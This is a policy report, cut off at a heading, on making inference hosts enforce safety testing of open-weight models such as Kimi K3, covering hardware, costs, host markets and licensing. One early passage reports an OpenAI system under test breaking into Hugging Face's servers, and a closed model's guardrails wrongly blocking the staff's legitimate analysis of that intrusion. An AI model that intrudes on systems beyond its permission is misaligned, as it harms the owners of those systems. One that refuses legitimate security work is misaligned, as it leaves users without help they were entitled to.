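# Cloud inference providers as an enforcement point for testing open-weight AI models

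## Open weights, hosted models and the gap in testing rules

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical values learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and alter it. The largest ones need far more hardware than an ordinary user owns, so many people use them through a host, also called an inference provider, which is a company that runs models on its own or rented machines and sells access over the internet.

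Several proposals in the United States would require developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. This requirement is hard to enforce once a developer has published the weights, so some writers on AI policy have proposed enforcing testing through the companies that run the models. The simplest version is a test-before-hosting rule, under which a host may serve a covered model only after it has passed specified safety tests.

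Much of the current debate concerns Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released the model on 16 July 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, it scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was priced far below comparable American models. Kimi K3 is a frontier-scale open model, meaning an open-weight model near the top of current capability and too large for an ordinary computer.

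### Downloading a model and renting one

Training sets a model's weights. Developers train models in large runs on thousands of accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) built for AI arithmetic. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer calculates an answer from the user's text and the weights, producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train a model once or a few times, while inference happens at every request for as long as anyone uses the model.

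A user who downloads a model and owns suitable machines can run it without anyone else seeing or refusing the requests, and the model keeps working whatever its developer later decides. Hugging Face, a website that distributes open models, relied on this in July 2026 after an OpenAI system under test had broken into its servers. Just Security reports that Hugging Face's staff first gave the intrusion data to a closed American model, whose guardrails misclassified the request as a hacking attempt and blocked it. They then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Z.ai, running on the company's own infrastructure.

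A hosted model runs in the host's data centre. Customers send requests and receive answers, but never hold the weights. They use a served system, which consists of the model and the host's filters, monitoring, settings and account checks. The host can change any of these, remove the model from its catalogue or close a customer's account.

Hosts sell access in more than one form. On a shared endpoint, the host picks the model, and many customers share it and pay by the token. On a dedicated endpoint, the host reserves hardware for one customer and runs a model that the customer picked or uploaded. Some companies only rent out accelerators, and the customer installs and runs the software. Someone who runs Kimi K3 that way is using a downloaded model in another company's data center.

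### Why a duty on the developer fails

Proposals for pre-release testing differ on who would test the models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Under a bill called the Great American AI Act, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, would run a network of vetted auditors. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban* describes the proposals' common core as tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or escape human control. A model that passed could enter the US market, but the authorities could order it off the market if later testing revealed a flaw.

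Every step of this is workable for a closed model, because the developer keeps the weights and can delay a launch or switch the service off. The duty would also work for an American developer of open models until it publishes the weights. For example, Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and a regulator could require tests first.

A US agency has no such leverage over Moonshot. It cannot order a company in China to withhold a model's weights, and the threat of losing the US market is less effective when Americans can download the model for free. A developer could also post weights under a pseudonym, which would leave the agency with no one to send an order to.

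Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also points out that no prohibition can recall Kimi K3's weights once someone has saved them on a server. If a regulator discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can tell the developer to take the file down, but every earlier copy will still work. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, so the version in use may not be the one that passed the tests.

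Governments can test open-weight models, but they lack a consequence to attach to a bad result. Testing is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, since a laboratory can download an open model as easily as anyone else. CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites their work as proof that governments can publish such results within days. The article, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, also reports that CAISI tested an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but the results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months.

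*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) starts from that lack. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects that the Trump administration's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight models. He wants them included, and he accepts that mandatory reviews are ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail, and that a ban needs some point at which officials can apply it.

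### From training runs to hosted models

The idea of using cloud companies as an enforcement point is older than Kimi K3 and began with a different problem. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese firms could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and nobody had to check who they were. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed closing this gap with a rule from banking that requires a business to verify a customer's identity before selling a service. Under the scheme, compute providers, the companies that supply computing power, would identify any customer whose use crossed a threshold, find out who ultimately owned that customer, report high-risk cases to the government and deny service where the rules required it.

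They argued that the cloud gives a government finer control than hardware sales do. An exporter cannot take a chip back or control what the buyer does with it, whereas a provider can limit or cut off rented computing at any time. Publishing a model's weights is similar to exporting a chip, while offering access to the model through a host is similar to renting out computing.

The banking precedent also shows the risk of leaving reporting rules unenforced. Egan and Heim report that American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

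*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) widened the scheme into four roles for compute providers. As a securer, a provider protects models and data against theft. As a record keeper, it records who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace incidents. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their activity matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it withholds computing power from those who break the rules. One of the paper's examples of enforcement is a provider refusing to deploy an unlicensed or non-compliant model, which is very close to a test-before-hosting rule.

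Both works, however, were mainly about training. Egan and Heim set large-scale inference aside in a footnote as a possible later policy tool. Heim and colleagues did cover deployment, but their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, and those services are the hosts at issue here. They added only that the four roles could still help if a government wanted to regulate such services.

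In an August 2026 essay, MacCarthy argues that users of a banned open-weight model would have to download the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that "those services can be reached by a US ban." He gives no figures on how many other companies could provide these services. He also treats download sites and hosts alike, although a download site has no further control over a user who already has the file, while a host handles every request. The limit he acknowledges is facilities and customers outside US jurisdiction, but he expects a ban to push banned models to the margins even where it cannot eliminate them.

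*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published the same month, starts from a concern about Chinese models in particular. It treats cloud providers, coding platforms and other software vendors as the primary targets for testing standards. Just Security's contributor adds that the Commerce Department could use an existing power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models.

The idea changes in several ways when it is applied to inference instead of training. Frontier training runs are easy to spot because of their size. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer would need tens of thousands of the best accelerators for about three months to reach it. Few customers ever rent that much, and a provider can identify them from its own billing records without looking at their code or data. If every provider able to host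 the run refuses, the model is never created.

Tested and untested models of the same size and design load the hardware in much the same way during inference. A host can therefore learn little from the amount of computing used, and the rule works only if the host knows which model is running. Heim and colleagues rated closing a customer's account as highly feasible, but they judged blocking a particular model impossible at the time unless the provider could see the customer's code or data. A refusal also comes late, when the weights already exist and another company may be willing to host them. Heim and colleagues thought the intrusion on privacy tolerable partly because their scheme affected a small number of large corporations. A rule on inference would affect more customers, and a popular hosted model may have customers of every size.

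But the move makes enforcement easier on shared endpoints. A provider that rents hardware for a training run depends on its customer to say what the run is for. A host with a shared endpoint chose and installed the model itself and advertises it by name, so it knows what it serves without monitoring anyone.

### Four conditions for a chokepoint

Whether hosts could carry such a rule depends on facts about their market. A group of suppliers is a chokepoint for a rule when four conditions hold, and evidence can settle each of them:

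1. There are few suppliers. The check is to count the companies that can serve the model and to see how much of the use passes through the largest.
2. Doing without them is expensive, in money, time or skill. The check is what a user would pay to run the model some other way.
3. The suppliers are within reach of the law, through their place of incorporation, their data centres or the payments they take.
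4. The suppliers can see the thing they are supposed to control. For a host, that means telling a covered model from any other.

Research on email spam illustrates these conditions. For *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 security conference paper, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the shops behind them. They wanted to find out whether the weakest link in the business was the domain registrars, the web hosts or the banks that took the card payments. They found that three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised.

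Banks were also harder to replace than domain names. A spammer who lost a domain name could buy another in minutes for a few dollars. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that a spammer who lost a bank might spend weeks finding a new one and forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars in revenue that the old bank had held back against refunds. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four months after the main study. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one bank was new to the researchers.

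The weak point was legal reach, because the banks were mostly abroad, in places such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, where the sales might not even have been illegal. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that the American banks that issue cards to shoppers could refuse to settle certain payments with the foreign banks on a list. There was enough information to do this, because every card payment carries a code for the type of goods, most sellers used the correct one, and a modest number of undercover purchases would keep the list current.

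Card networks and the owners of counterfeited brands soon put pressure on the banks. McCoy and colleagues found that a focused campaign against the merchant accounts of counterfeit software sellers decimated their card sales. Interventions in pharmaceuticals were less careful. Some programmes closed, others lost orders or turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and the survivors developed countermeasures. This evidence suggests that pressure on a chokepoint must be sustained to remain effective.

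The same research showed that web hosting was a poor place to intervene. Thousands of companies offered it, criminals could also use millions of hijacked computers, and Levchenko and colleagues saw servers advertised for as little as $30 a month by operators who ignored complaints. But far fewer computers can run Kimi K3 than can host a spam page. The following sections cover whether frontier-scale open models and the companies that host them meet the four conditions, beginning with the hardware.

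## The hardware needed to run a frontier-scale open model

To run a model, a computer needs enough memory to hold the model's weights and a working record of each conversation. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read that memory, limits how fast it produces tokens. Anyone who runs Kimi K3 without a host has to supply both the memory and the bandwidth, so the hardware largely determines how much that costs.

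### Storing the weights

The memory needed to store a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bits used for each one, divided by the eight bits in a byte. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a 4-bit format. That gives 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB).

The published file is larger, at about 1.56 TB, because only part of the model uses 4 bits. AMD (2026) added up the file's components to see whether K3 would fit on AMD's chips. Blocks called routed experts take up 1,446 GB, and everything else takes up 114 GB, most of it at 16 bits per parameter. The average across the whole model is about 4.49 bits per parameter, according to *deploying kimi k3 in 4 bit on a single 8xb300 pod*, a guide from Runpod, which rents out accelerators.

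K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model splits most layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small selector sends each token to a few of them. Nearly every layer of K3 has 896 routed experts, of which each token uses 16, and two shared experts that all tokens use. Each token therefore uses only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters. This reduces the arithmetic and the amount of data read from memory, but the machine still has to keep every expert loaded because the next token may go to different ones.

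The usual building block is a server with eight accelerators. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the small hosting company Umans, gives the combined memory of eight Nvidia B200 chips as 1,536 GB, which is about 25 GB too little for the weights alone. Eight of the newer B300 chips hold 2,304 GB. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the launch guide from the widely used open-source inference program vLLM, therefore gives the minimum as one server of eight B300s or two servers of eight B200s. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips are also enough, since each has as much memory as a B300. For older Nvidia chips, *Kimi K3*, part of the documentation for the rival program SGLang, lists 16 H200s or 32 H100s.

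People who run smaller models at home usually shrink them first by quantization, or storing each weight in fewer bits. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how the program llama.cpp used 4-bit weights to fit a 7-billion-parameter model into ordinary computer memory, which reduced precision and sometimes quality. Moonshot has already used most of this saving by training K3 to work at 4 bits, and Runpod notes that no 16-bit version exists to compress. Cutting the experts to 2 bits would still leave about 800 GB and would probably make the answers worse.

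### Storing the conversations

A model also needs memory for the text it is processing. For each token in a conversation, most models store intermediate results and reuse them when processing later tokens. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the conversation.

K3 needs unusually little memory for each conversation. Of its 93 layers, 69 compress the conversation into a record of fixed size, and only 24 store something for every token. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), by the group that develops SGLang, reports that on an eight-chip server the fixed record takes about 54 MB per chip and the rest takes about 27 KB per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens thus needs roughly 2.8 GB on each chip in the simplest arrangement, where every chip holds a full copy of the per-token part. SGLang can also divide that part among the chips.

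Each chip in AMD's eight-chip server has 309 GB of memory. K3's weights take up 205 GB of that, including some parts duplicated on every chip. The model accepts up to about a million tokens at once, and AMD calculates that a conversation of that length takes up about 14.5 GB per chip at 8-bit precision. One very long conversation fits easily in the remaining memory, and so do dozens of short ones.

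The remaining space limits how many people can share the server. In SGLang's standard set-up for eight B300s, the fixed records leave room for 101 requests at once, or 68 with a common technique for speeding up answers. Adding chips raises this limit, which greatly affects cost.

### The speed limit for one user

To produce a token, the processor must read every weight that the token uses. With a single user, reading the weights usually takes longer than the calculation, as Lee and colleagues also note for models on home computers. The maximum speed in tokens per second is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token.

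K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so at 4 bits each, a computer must read roughly 52 GB from memory to generate each token. A high-end desktop with a memory bandwidth of 800 GB per second could then produce at most about 15 tokens a second, even if it had enough memory to hold the whole model.

The real limit is lower, because the parts that every token uses are mostly stored at 16 bits. According to AMD's inventory, 16 of the 896 experts across all layers take up about 26 GB, while the attention layers, shared experts and other constantly used parts take up about 111 GB. The same desktop would therefore have to read about 137 GB for each token, which limits it to at most 6 tokens a second.

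An accelerator's memory is much faster. AMD lists 8 TB per second for one MI355X, so eight of them could read K3's active weights about 467 times a second. Actual speeds are well below this. vLLM's developers measured 111 tokens a second for one user on eight Nvidia GB300s, which are of the same generation as the MI355X, and only 118 on sixteen. The chips have to exchange partial results in every layer, and adding chips does not shorten the time this takes. When LMSYS began work on K3, its software generated 44 tokens a second for a single request. LMSYS raised this to 113, mainly by merging small operations and speeding up the exchanges between chips.

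Speculative decoding gets around part of the limit. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. With seven guesses per pass, vLLM's developers reached 331 tokens a second on eight chips and 370 on sixteen. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass in coding and 2.6 in creative writing.

### Why sharing makes hosting cheap

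A server that answers one user reads 137 GB to produce one token. If several users are waiting, it can group their requests into a batch, reading each weight once and applying it to every request. In a dense model, a batch of 32 requests cuts the reading per token to one thirty-second, and the extra arithmetic adds little time until the processor is fully occupied.

Batching works less well for a mixture-of-experts model, because different requests use different experts. Each K3 token uses 16 of 896 experts in a layer, or one in 56. If the selection were random, a batch of *B* tokens would use a share of 1 − (55/56)^*B* of the experts. The table applies this formula to AMD's file sizes.

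| Requests in the batch | Share of experts read | Weights read per pass | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 8 | 13% | 305 GB | 38 GB |
| 32 | 44% | 745 GB | 23 GB |
| 256 | 99% | 1,543 GB | 6 GB |
| 1,024 | 100% | 1,558 GB | 1.5 GB |

With 32 requests, a dense model that reads 137 GB per pass would need only 4.3 GB per token, but K3 still needs 23 GB. At 256 requests, nearly all of K3's experts are in use, and further requests add almost no weight reads. Expert selection is not random in practice, and requests on similar subjects probably share more experts than the formula predicts. The server must also read each conversation's own stored results, which other requests cannot share. For long conversations, these reads become a large part of the total.

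The same arithmetic shows why speculative decoding helps a slow machine less than a fast one. Checking seven guesses means processing eight tokens together, which requires reading about 305 GB. The 800 GB-per-second desktop could do this 2.6 times a second, producing about 12 tokens a second in coding and 7 in creative writing, before counting the draft model's work.

A batch of several hundred requests needs more memory for conversations than one server has left. In its launch post, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI (2026) therefore recommends far more hardware than the minimum, in systems of 64 or more accelerators with very fast connections between them. Each chip can then hold a few experts from every layer and receive tokens for them from the whole group. Every expert processes enough tokens to justify reading it from memory, and the chips have more memory left for conversations. Google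 Cloud similarly recommends racks that join 72 Nvidia chips.

Measurements at three scales show the effect:

- On 16 older H200s, a user who posted a deployment report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page got 16.8 tokens a second from a single request and 147 in total from 54 simultaneous requests. The typical wait for an answer of about 500 tokens rose from 28 seconds to 60.
- On 16 B200s, the cloud company Lambda measured 298 output tokens a second from 32 requests, or 9.3 for each user. Its test used long prompts of 8,192 tokens, which take up part of the machine's time.
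- On a large shared system, LMSYS reports 2,633 tokens a second per chip. One user who has eight chips to himself gets about 14 per chip.

Chips, software and prompts differed between these tests, so sharing alone does not explain the gap between 14 and 2,633. But the H200 test used the same machine throughout, and that machine's output still grew almost ninefold.

### Cost per million tokens

*Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, converts measured speeds into costs. It uses July 2026 estimates of the hourly cost of each chip to a very large cloud company that owns it: $2.31 for a GB300, $2.26 for a B300 and $1.22 for an H200. The costs assume the machine is never idle, so the last column below adjusts them for assumed hours of use.

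| Arrangement | Requests at once | Cost per million tokens, never idle | Assumed use | Cost per million tokens, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy host, GB300s | about 171 | $0.036 | 80% of the time | $0.045 |
| Company server, B300s | about 7 | $0.14 | half the time | $0.28 |
| One person, B300s | about 1 | $0.30 | 2 hours a day | $3.60 |
| One person, H200s | about 1 | $4.85 | 2 hours a day | $58 |

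On these assumptions, the half-idle company server costs about six times as much per token as the busy host, and the same type of server used by one person costs about 80 times as much as the busy host. Idle time accounts for most of the difference between the company and the individual, because a server costs the same whether or not anyone is using it.

The figures look low because they count input and output tokens together. SemiAnalysis tests with recorded traffic from AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and send the model a long history at each step. A server can process input tokens in parallel and reuse stored results for text it has already seen. At $0.30 per million tokens, an eight-chip B300 server would handle about 60 million tokens an hour. Even at the 331 tokens a second that vLLM's developers measured, one user would receive only 1.2 million output tokens in an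 hour, so at least 95% of the tokens must be input.

A host charges its customers more than its own costs. Moonshot AI's prices per million tokens are $0.30 for input it has already stored, $3 for new input and $15 for output. If 2% of an agent's tokens are output and 90% of its input is already stored (Moonshot reports a higher share for coding), the average price is about $0.86 per million tokens. The person with a B300 server would pay about four times this price, while the half-idle company server would cost a third of it.

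A company with steady demand may therefore have little financial reason to use a host. The comparison somewhat understates the company's costs, since it would probably pay more for chips and power than a large cloud provider does and would need staff to run the server. Even at twice the hardware cost, though, it would pay $0.56 per million tokens. Individuals, small firms and anyone whose demand comes in bursts save much more by using a host.

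On older chips, however, running the model costs well above Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens. The 16 H200s in the Hugging Face user's test would cost $19.52 an hour at SemiAnalysis' rate, which comes to about $323 per million output tokens with one request at a time and $37 with 54 at once. Those tests used short prompts, so input tokens add little to either the hardware cost or Moonshot's charge.

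The total bill may matter more to a small user than the cost per token. Eight B300s at $2.26 an hour each cost about $158,000 a year. A user who needs a million output tokens a day would pay Moonshot about $5,500 a year, plus the charge for input tokens.

### Smaller open models

K3 is an extreme case, and other large open models need less hardware. The table gives the memory their weights need and the smallest hardware that can run them. The entries for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are calculations from Umans' comparison of their sizes with K3's, and the 4-bit and 8-bit figures show what each precision would require.

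| Model | Total parameters | Memory for weights | Smallest hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 8 B300s or 16 B200s (vLLM) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 1.6 trillion | 0.8 TB at 4 bits, 1.6 TB at 8 bits | 8 H200s at 4 bits, 8 B300s at 8 bits (calculated) |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1 TB at 8 bits | 16 H200s (Moonshot AI) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 0.5 TB at 4 bits | 8 H200s (Moonshot AI) |
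| GLM-5.2 | about 0.7 trillion | 0.35 TB at 4 bits, 0.7 TB at 8 bits | 8 H200s at either precision (calculated) |

The two Kimi K2 entries show why a model needs more memory than its weights occupy. Eight H200s hold 1,128 GB, so the 8-bit weights would just fit, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* specifies 16 H200s to support conversations of 256,000 tokens. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* specifies eight for the 4-bit version.

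Active parameters have grown along with total size. Kimi K2 used 32 billion parameters per token, according to its developer's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). K3 uses more than three times as many. An older model the size of K2 is therefore easier to store than K3 and runs faster on slow memory. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face ran on its own machines after the July break-in, is about a quarter the size of K3. A company with one server of eight H200s can run GLM-5.2 but would need a second server for K3.

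### What small hardware can still do

A small computer can do almost all of this, but slowly. A machine without 1.56 TB of fast memory can keep the weights on a drive and load the experts as it needs them. If it has enough memory for the 111 GB of weights that every token uses, and its drive reads 10 GB per second, loading the other 26 GB that each token needs takes 2.6 seconds. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a hard question might take 10,000 tokens, or about seven hours.

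A computer with 2 TB of ordinary memory and a bandwidth of 800 GB per second could hold the whole model and finish the same answer in about half an hour, compared with 90 seconds on the eight-chip server that vLLM's developers measured. Half an hour may be acceptable for a single important question, but an agent that works through millions of tokens would need days or weeks on this computer, and a service with many customers could not use it.

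For users who can get the accelerators, the software is a smaller obstacle. The Hugging Face user had K3 running on H200s within about a day of the weights' release, although most official instructions assumed newer chips. A memory fault made the first program unusable on that hardware, but the second worked after two settings changes. A cold start took 13 minutes. This work requires an experienced engineer, but it does not require Moonshot's cooperation. Umans also began offering the model on the first day without a partnership.

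Users can also rent the accelerators instead of buying them. Runpod's guide explains how to install K3 on a rented server with eight B300s. The server would cost about $18 an hour at SemiAnalysis' rate for owners, and somewhat more with the rental company's margin. Someone who needs the model for an afternoon can therefore avoid the shared endpoints for perhaps a few hundred dollars, but still depends on a company that owns the chips.

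## The companies that host open models

Several companies may be involved in serving Kimi K3 to a user. One sells access, another runs the model, and a third may own the chips. Each can refuse to provide a different service, so the effect of a testing rule depends on which of them it binds.

### From the customer to the chips

A router such as OpenRouter sells access to many models through one account. The customer names a model, and the router passes the request to a host that offers it. The router decides which models and hosts to list, but it does not run the models. Some routers also provide automatic failover, which sends a request to another host when the first one fails. The host DeepInfra recommends a router called CometAPI to K3 customers who need failover.

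The host of a shared endpoint chooses which models to offer. In February 2026, for example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced that Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, would offer Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and four others. The host can also choose its customers. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, reserves the right to suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach of its terms.

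Dedicated endpoints give the customer more control over which model runs. Together AI (2026), an American host, sells K3 in shared, reserved and dedicated forms. Its customers can also train K3 further on their own data and deploy the result directly. Together AI still operates the machines and could refuse to host a model, but the customer determines the weights.

Amazon's service for uploaded models is stricter, because it accepts only designs on a fixed list. *AWS Deployment Reference* (2026), a survey of how to run open models on Amazon's cloud, found in August that the list did not include the designs of K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and two other new models. They were missing because of technical compatibility, not safety, but a host could use a similar list to keep out untested models.

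Customers who rent bare machines can install whatever they like on them. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* describes two ways to set up K3 on machines rented from Amazon. Amazon could therefore leave K3 out of Bedrock and still earn money from customers who run it on rented machines.

Suppose a programmer asks K3, through OpenRouter, to fix a fault in some code. OpenRouter can close the programmer's account or stop offering K3. Otherwise it forwards the request to a host, which can reject the request, stop offering K3 or stop doing business with OpenRouter. The host's customer is OpenRouter, so the host may not know who the programmer is. If the host rents its accelerators, their owner has a contract only with the host and does not handle individual requests. The owner can end the rental, but that would also cut off every other model on the same machines. If the host owns its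 accelerators, as DeepInfra says it does, only OpenRouter and the host could refuse service.

The company that bills the customer may be neither a router nor the host. Microsoft sells K3 through Foundry, its platform for AI models, but Fireworks AI, a specialist inference company, hosts it. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft handles purchasing, identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks supplies the inference software and capacity. In its catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, Microsoft labels the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems.

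OpenAI has a similar arrangement with the American host Baseten, which runs K3 for companies using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. TechNode's *Kimi K3 enters OpenAI’s enterprise Codex channel and billing system* (2026) reports that these companies can count K3 towards the amount they have already agreed to spend with OpenAI. A rule could apply to the companies that sell access to K3 (Microsoft and OpenAI) or to those that run it (Fireworks and Baseten).

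### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot faced a problem much like a regulator's when it published K3. It wanted something from the model's users but could not control a file that anyone could copy, so it placed the obligation on large hosts.

Earlier Kimi licences asked for much less. As Willison (2026) explains, the Kimi K2 licence of July 2025 required only that very successful commercial products display the model's name. K3's licence keeps a similar clause and adds one for hosts. Under the text that Moonshot AI published with the weights, a company needs a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 or its derivatives if it meets two tests:

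- The company or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business. This means giving outsiders access to inference or fine-tuning in a way that lets them control the inputs, parameters or training data to a meaningful degree.
- The company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

The second test counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3 or hosting. An independent host with $3 million in sales needs no agreement, but a host of the same size needs one if its parent company earns $30 million. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, an analysis published the day the weights were released, calls the threshold "comically low" and says almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it.

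The definition excludes routers, which only relay requests to models hosted by others, and finished products that use the model only inside specific features. Internal use is free for a company of any size, and so is use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". The licence does not mention companies that only rent out machines, but they probably fall outside the definition because they don't give customers access to a model.

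The clause therefore puts a duty on companies that run the model or its derivatives for others, but exempts small hosts. A rule requiring tests before hosting could be structured the same way. Moonshot, however, wants a share of the revenue, and Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reports that it was seeking up to 30% of what the American clouds earned from K3.

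Hosts can probably afford to pay Moonshot 30% of their revenue from K3. DeepInfra (2026) charges 5% less than Moonshot for the model. For the agent traffic described in the previous section, Moonshot's average price is about $0.86 per million tokens, so DeepInfra's would be about $0.82. After paying Moonshot, a host at that price would keep $0.57. SemiAnalysis' figures put the hardware cost of a busy, very large host at about $0.05. A smaller host could have costs several times as high and still make a profit. DeepInfra's discount therefore doesn't show whether it pays Moonshot. But hosts have a financial incentive to ignore the licence, because one that did could cut its price by nearly a third without losing income on each token.

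### How hosts took up Kimi K3

For the first eleven days, from 16 to 27 July, customers could get K3 only from Moonshot. The company did not have enough computing power to meet demand and, according to Interconnected, had to pause new sign-ups. Other hosts could supply the missing capacity once the weights were released.

Baseten began selling access to Kimi K3 on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights. In *How to build a day zero API for Kimi K3*, Baseten thanks Moonshot for sharing the weights early. Google Cloud also announced "Day 0" support, but its offer was closer to bare rental. It was supplying machines and tested instructions to customers who wanted to run K3 themselves. IBTimes UK's *Google Helps Chinese Firm Accused by White House of Copying US AI* reports that a Google source clarified this after the announcement had given the impression of a hosted service.

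More suppliers followed within days. On 29 July, Together AI announced a partnership with Moonshot that covers K3 and all of the company's later open models. The same day, DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reported support from Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's Ascend accelerators. By 30 July, Microsoft's customers could use K3 through Fireworks.

Amazon took longer to add new open models. In mid-August, *AWS Deployment Reference* found Kimi K2.5 in the Bedrock catalogue but not the newest open models. Later that month, Reuters reported that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 in return for a share of the revenue. Unresolved points included how to divide the revenue, who would have access to data and how to audit token usage. At the time, US officials were accusing Moonshot of copying an American model.

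Amazon made K3 generally available on Bedrock on 18 September, 53 days after the weights were released. Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3*, a Vietnamese article based on Amazon's announcement, says that customers can call it from every Bedrock region. Amazon applies the same access controls, encryption and auditing to K3 as to the closed models in its catalogue. The arrangement between OpenAI and Baseten became public at the end of September.

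MacCarthy argues that a US ban could reach open models through Hugging Face and the servers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But specialist providers did most of the early hosting of K3. For the first seven weeks, Amazon did not have the model in its catalogue, Microsoft's customers got it from Fireworks, and Google had announced only machines and instructions for running it. A ban on the three large clouds would have affected any specialist providers that rented chips from them, but not those with their own hardware.

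### Who signed an agreement with Moonshot

The evidence that hosts complied with the licence ranges from public announcements to unnamed sources.

| Company | K3 service | Evidence of an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Shared, reserved and dedicated | Announced a partnership, without financial terms |
| Baseten | Shared | Received the weights from Moonshot before release |
| Amazon | Shared, through Bedrock | Chinese press reports of revenue sharing |
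| Alibaba Cloud | Shared | Chinese press reports of a similar deal |
| Chinasoft International | Not specified | Said in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement |
| Umans | Shared | None: it began without a partnership |

One of the reports about Amazon and Alibaba Cloud, TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, a Chinese news item of 21 September, says that cloud companies pay Moonshot according to how much their customers use the model, but it names no source for these terms. In August, Amazon declined to comment when Reuters asked about the talks. Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, which they did not name.

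Fireworks and DeepInfra sell K3 openly, which is consistent with their having signed an agreement but does not prove that they did. Umans could lawfully host K3 without an agreement if the combined revenue of Umans and any affiliates was below the threshold.

Most large hosts thus seem to have accepted Moonshot's terms, and the two Chinese companies in the table reportedly did too. None of these cases shows what happens when a host in a third country refuses to sign. Moonshot would then have to sue under that country's law or withhold later models from the host.

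Moonshot could also offer hosts something in return. Baseten got the weights early enough to serve the model on release day, and Together AI can advertise a service that Moonshot has validated, with access to each future model at launch. A regulator enforcing a testing rule has no such benefits to offer and would have to rely on penalties. It would also ask hosts to withhold a product, whereas Moonshot asks them to sell as much as possible and share the proceeds. The hosts' cooperation with Moonshot shows that the main suppliers are identifiable and can accept conditions on a downloadable model, but it is weak evidence that they would obey a rule that cost them sales.

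The agreements may nevertheless help a regulator. Interconnected argues that a contract with Moonshot gives the US government a clear business transaction to restrict, which a download alone may not. Hosts that pay by use must also count the tokens K3 processes, and a regulator could ask for those counts.

### How much use goes through hosts

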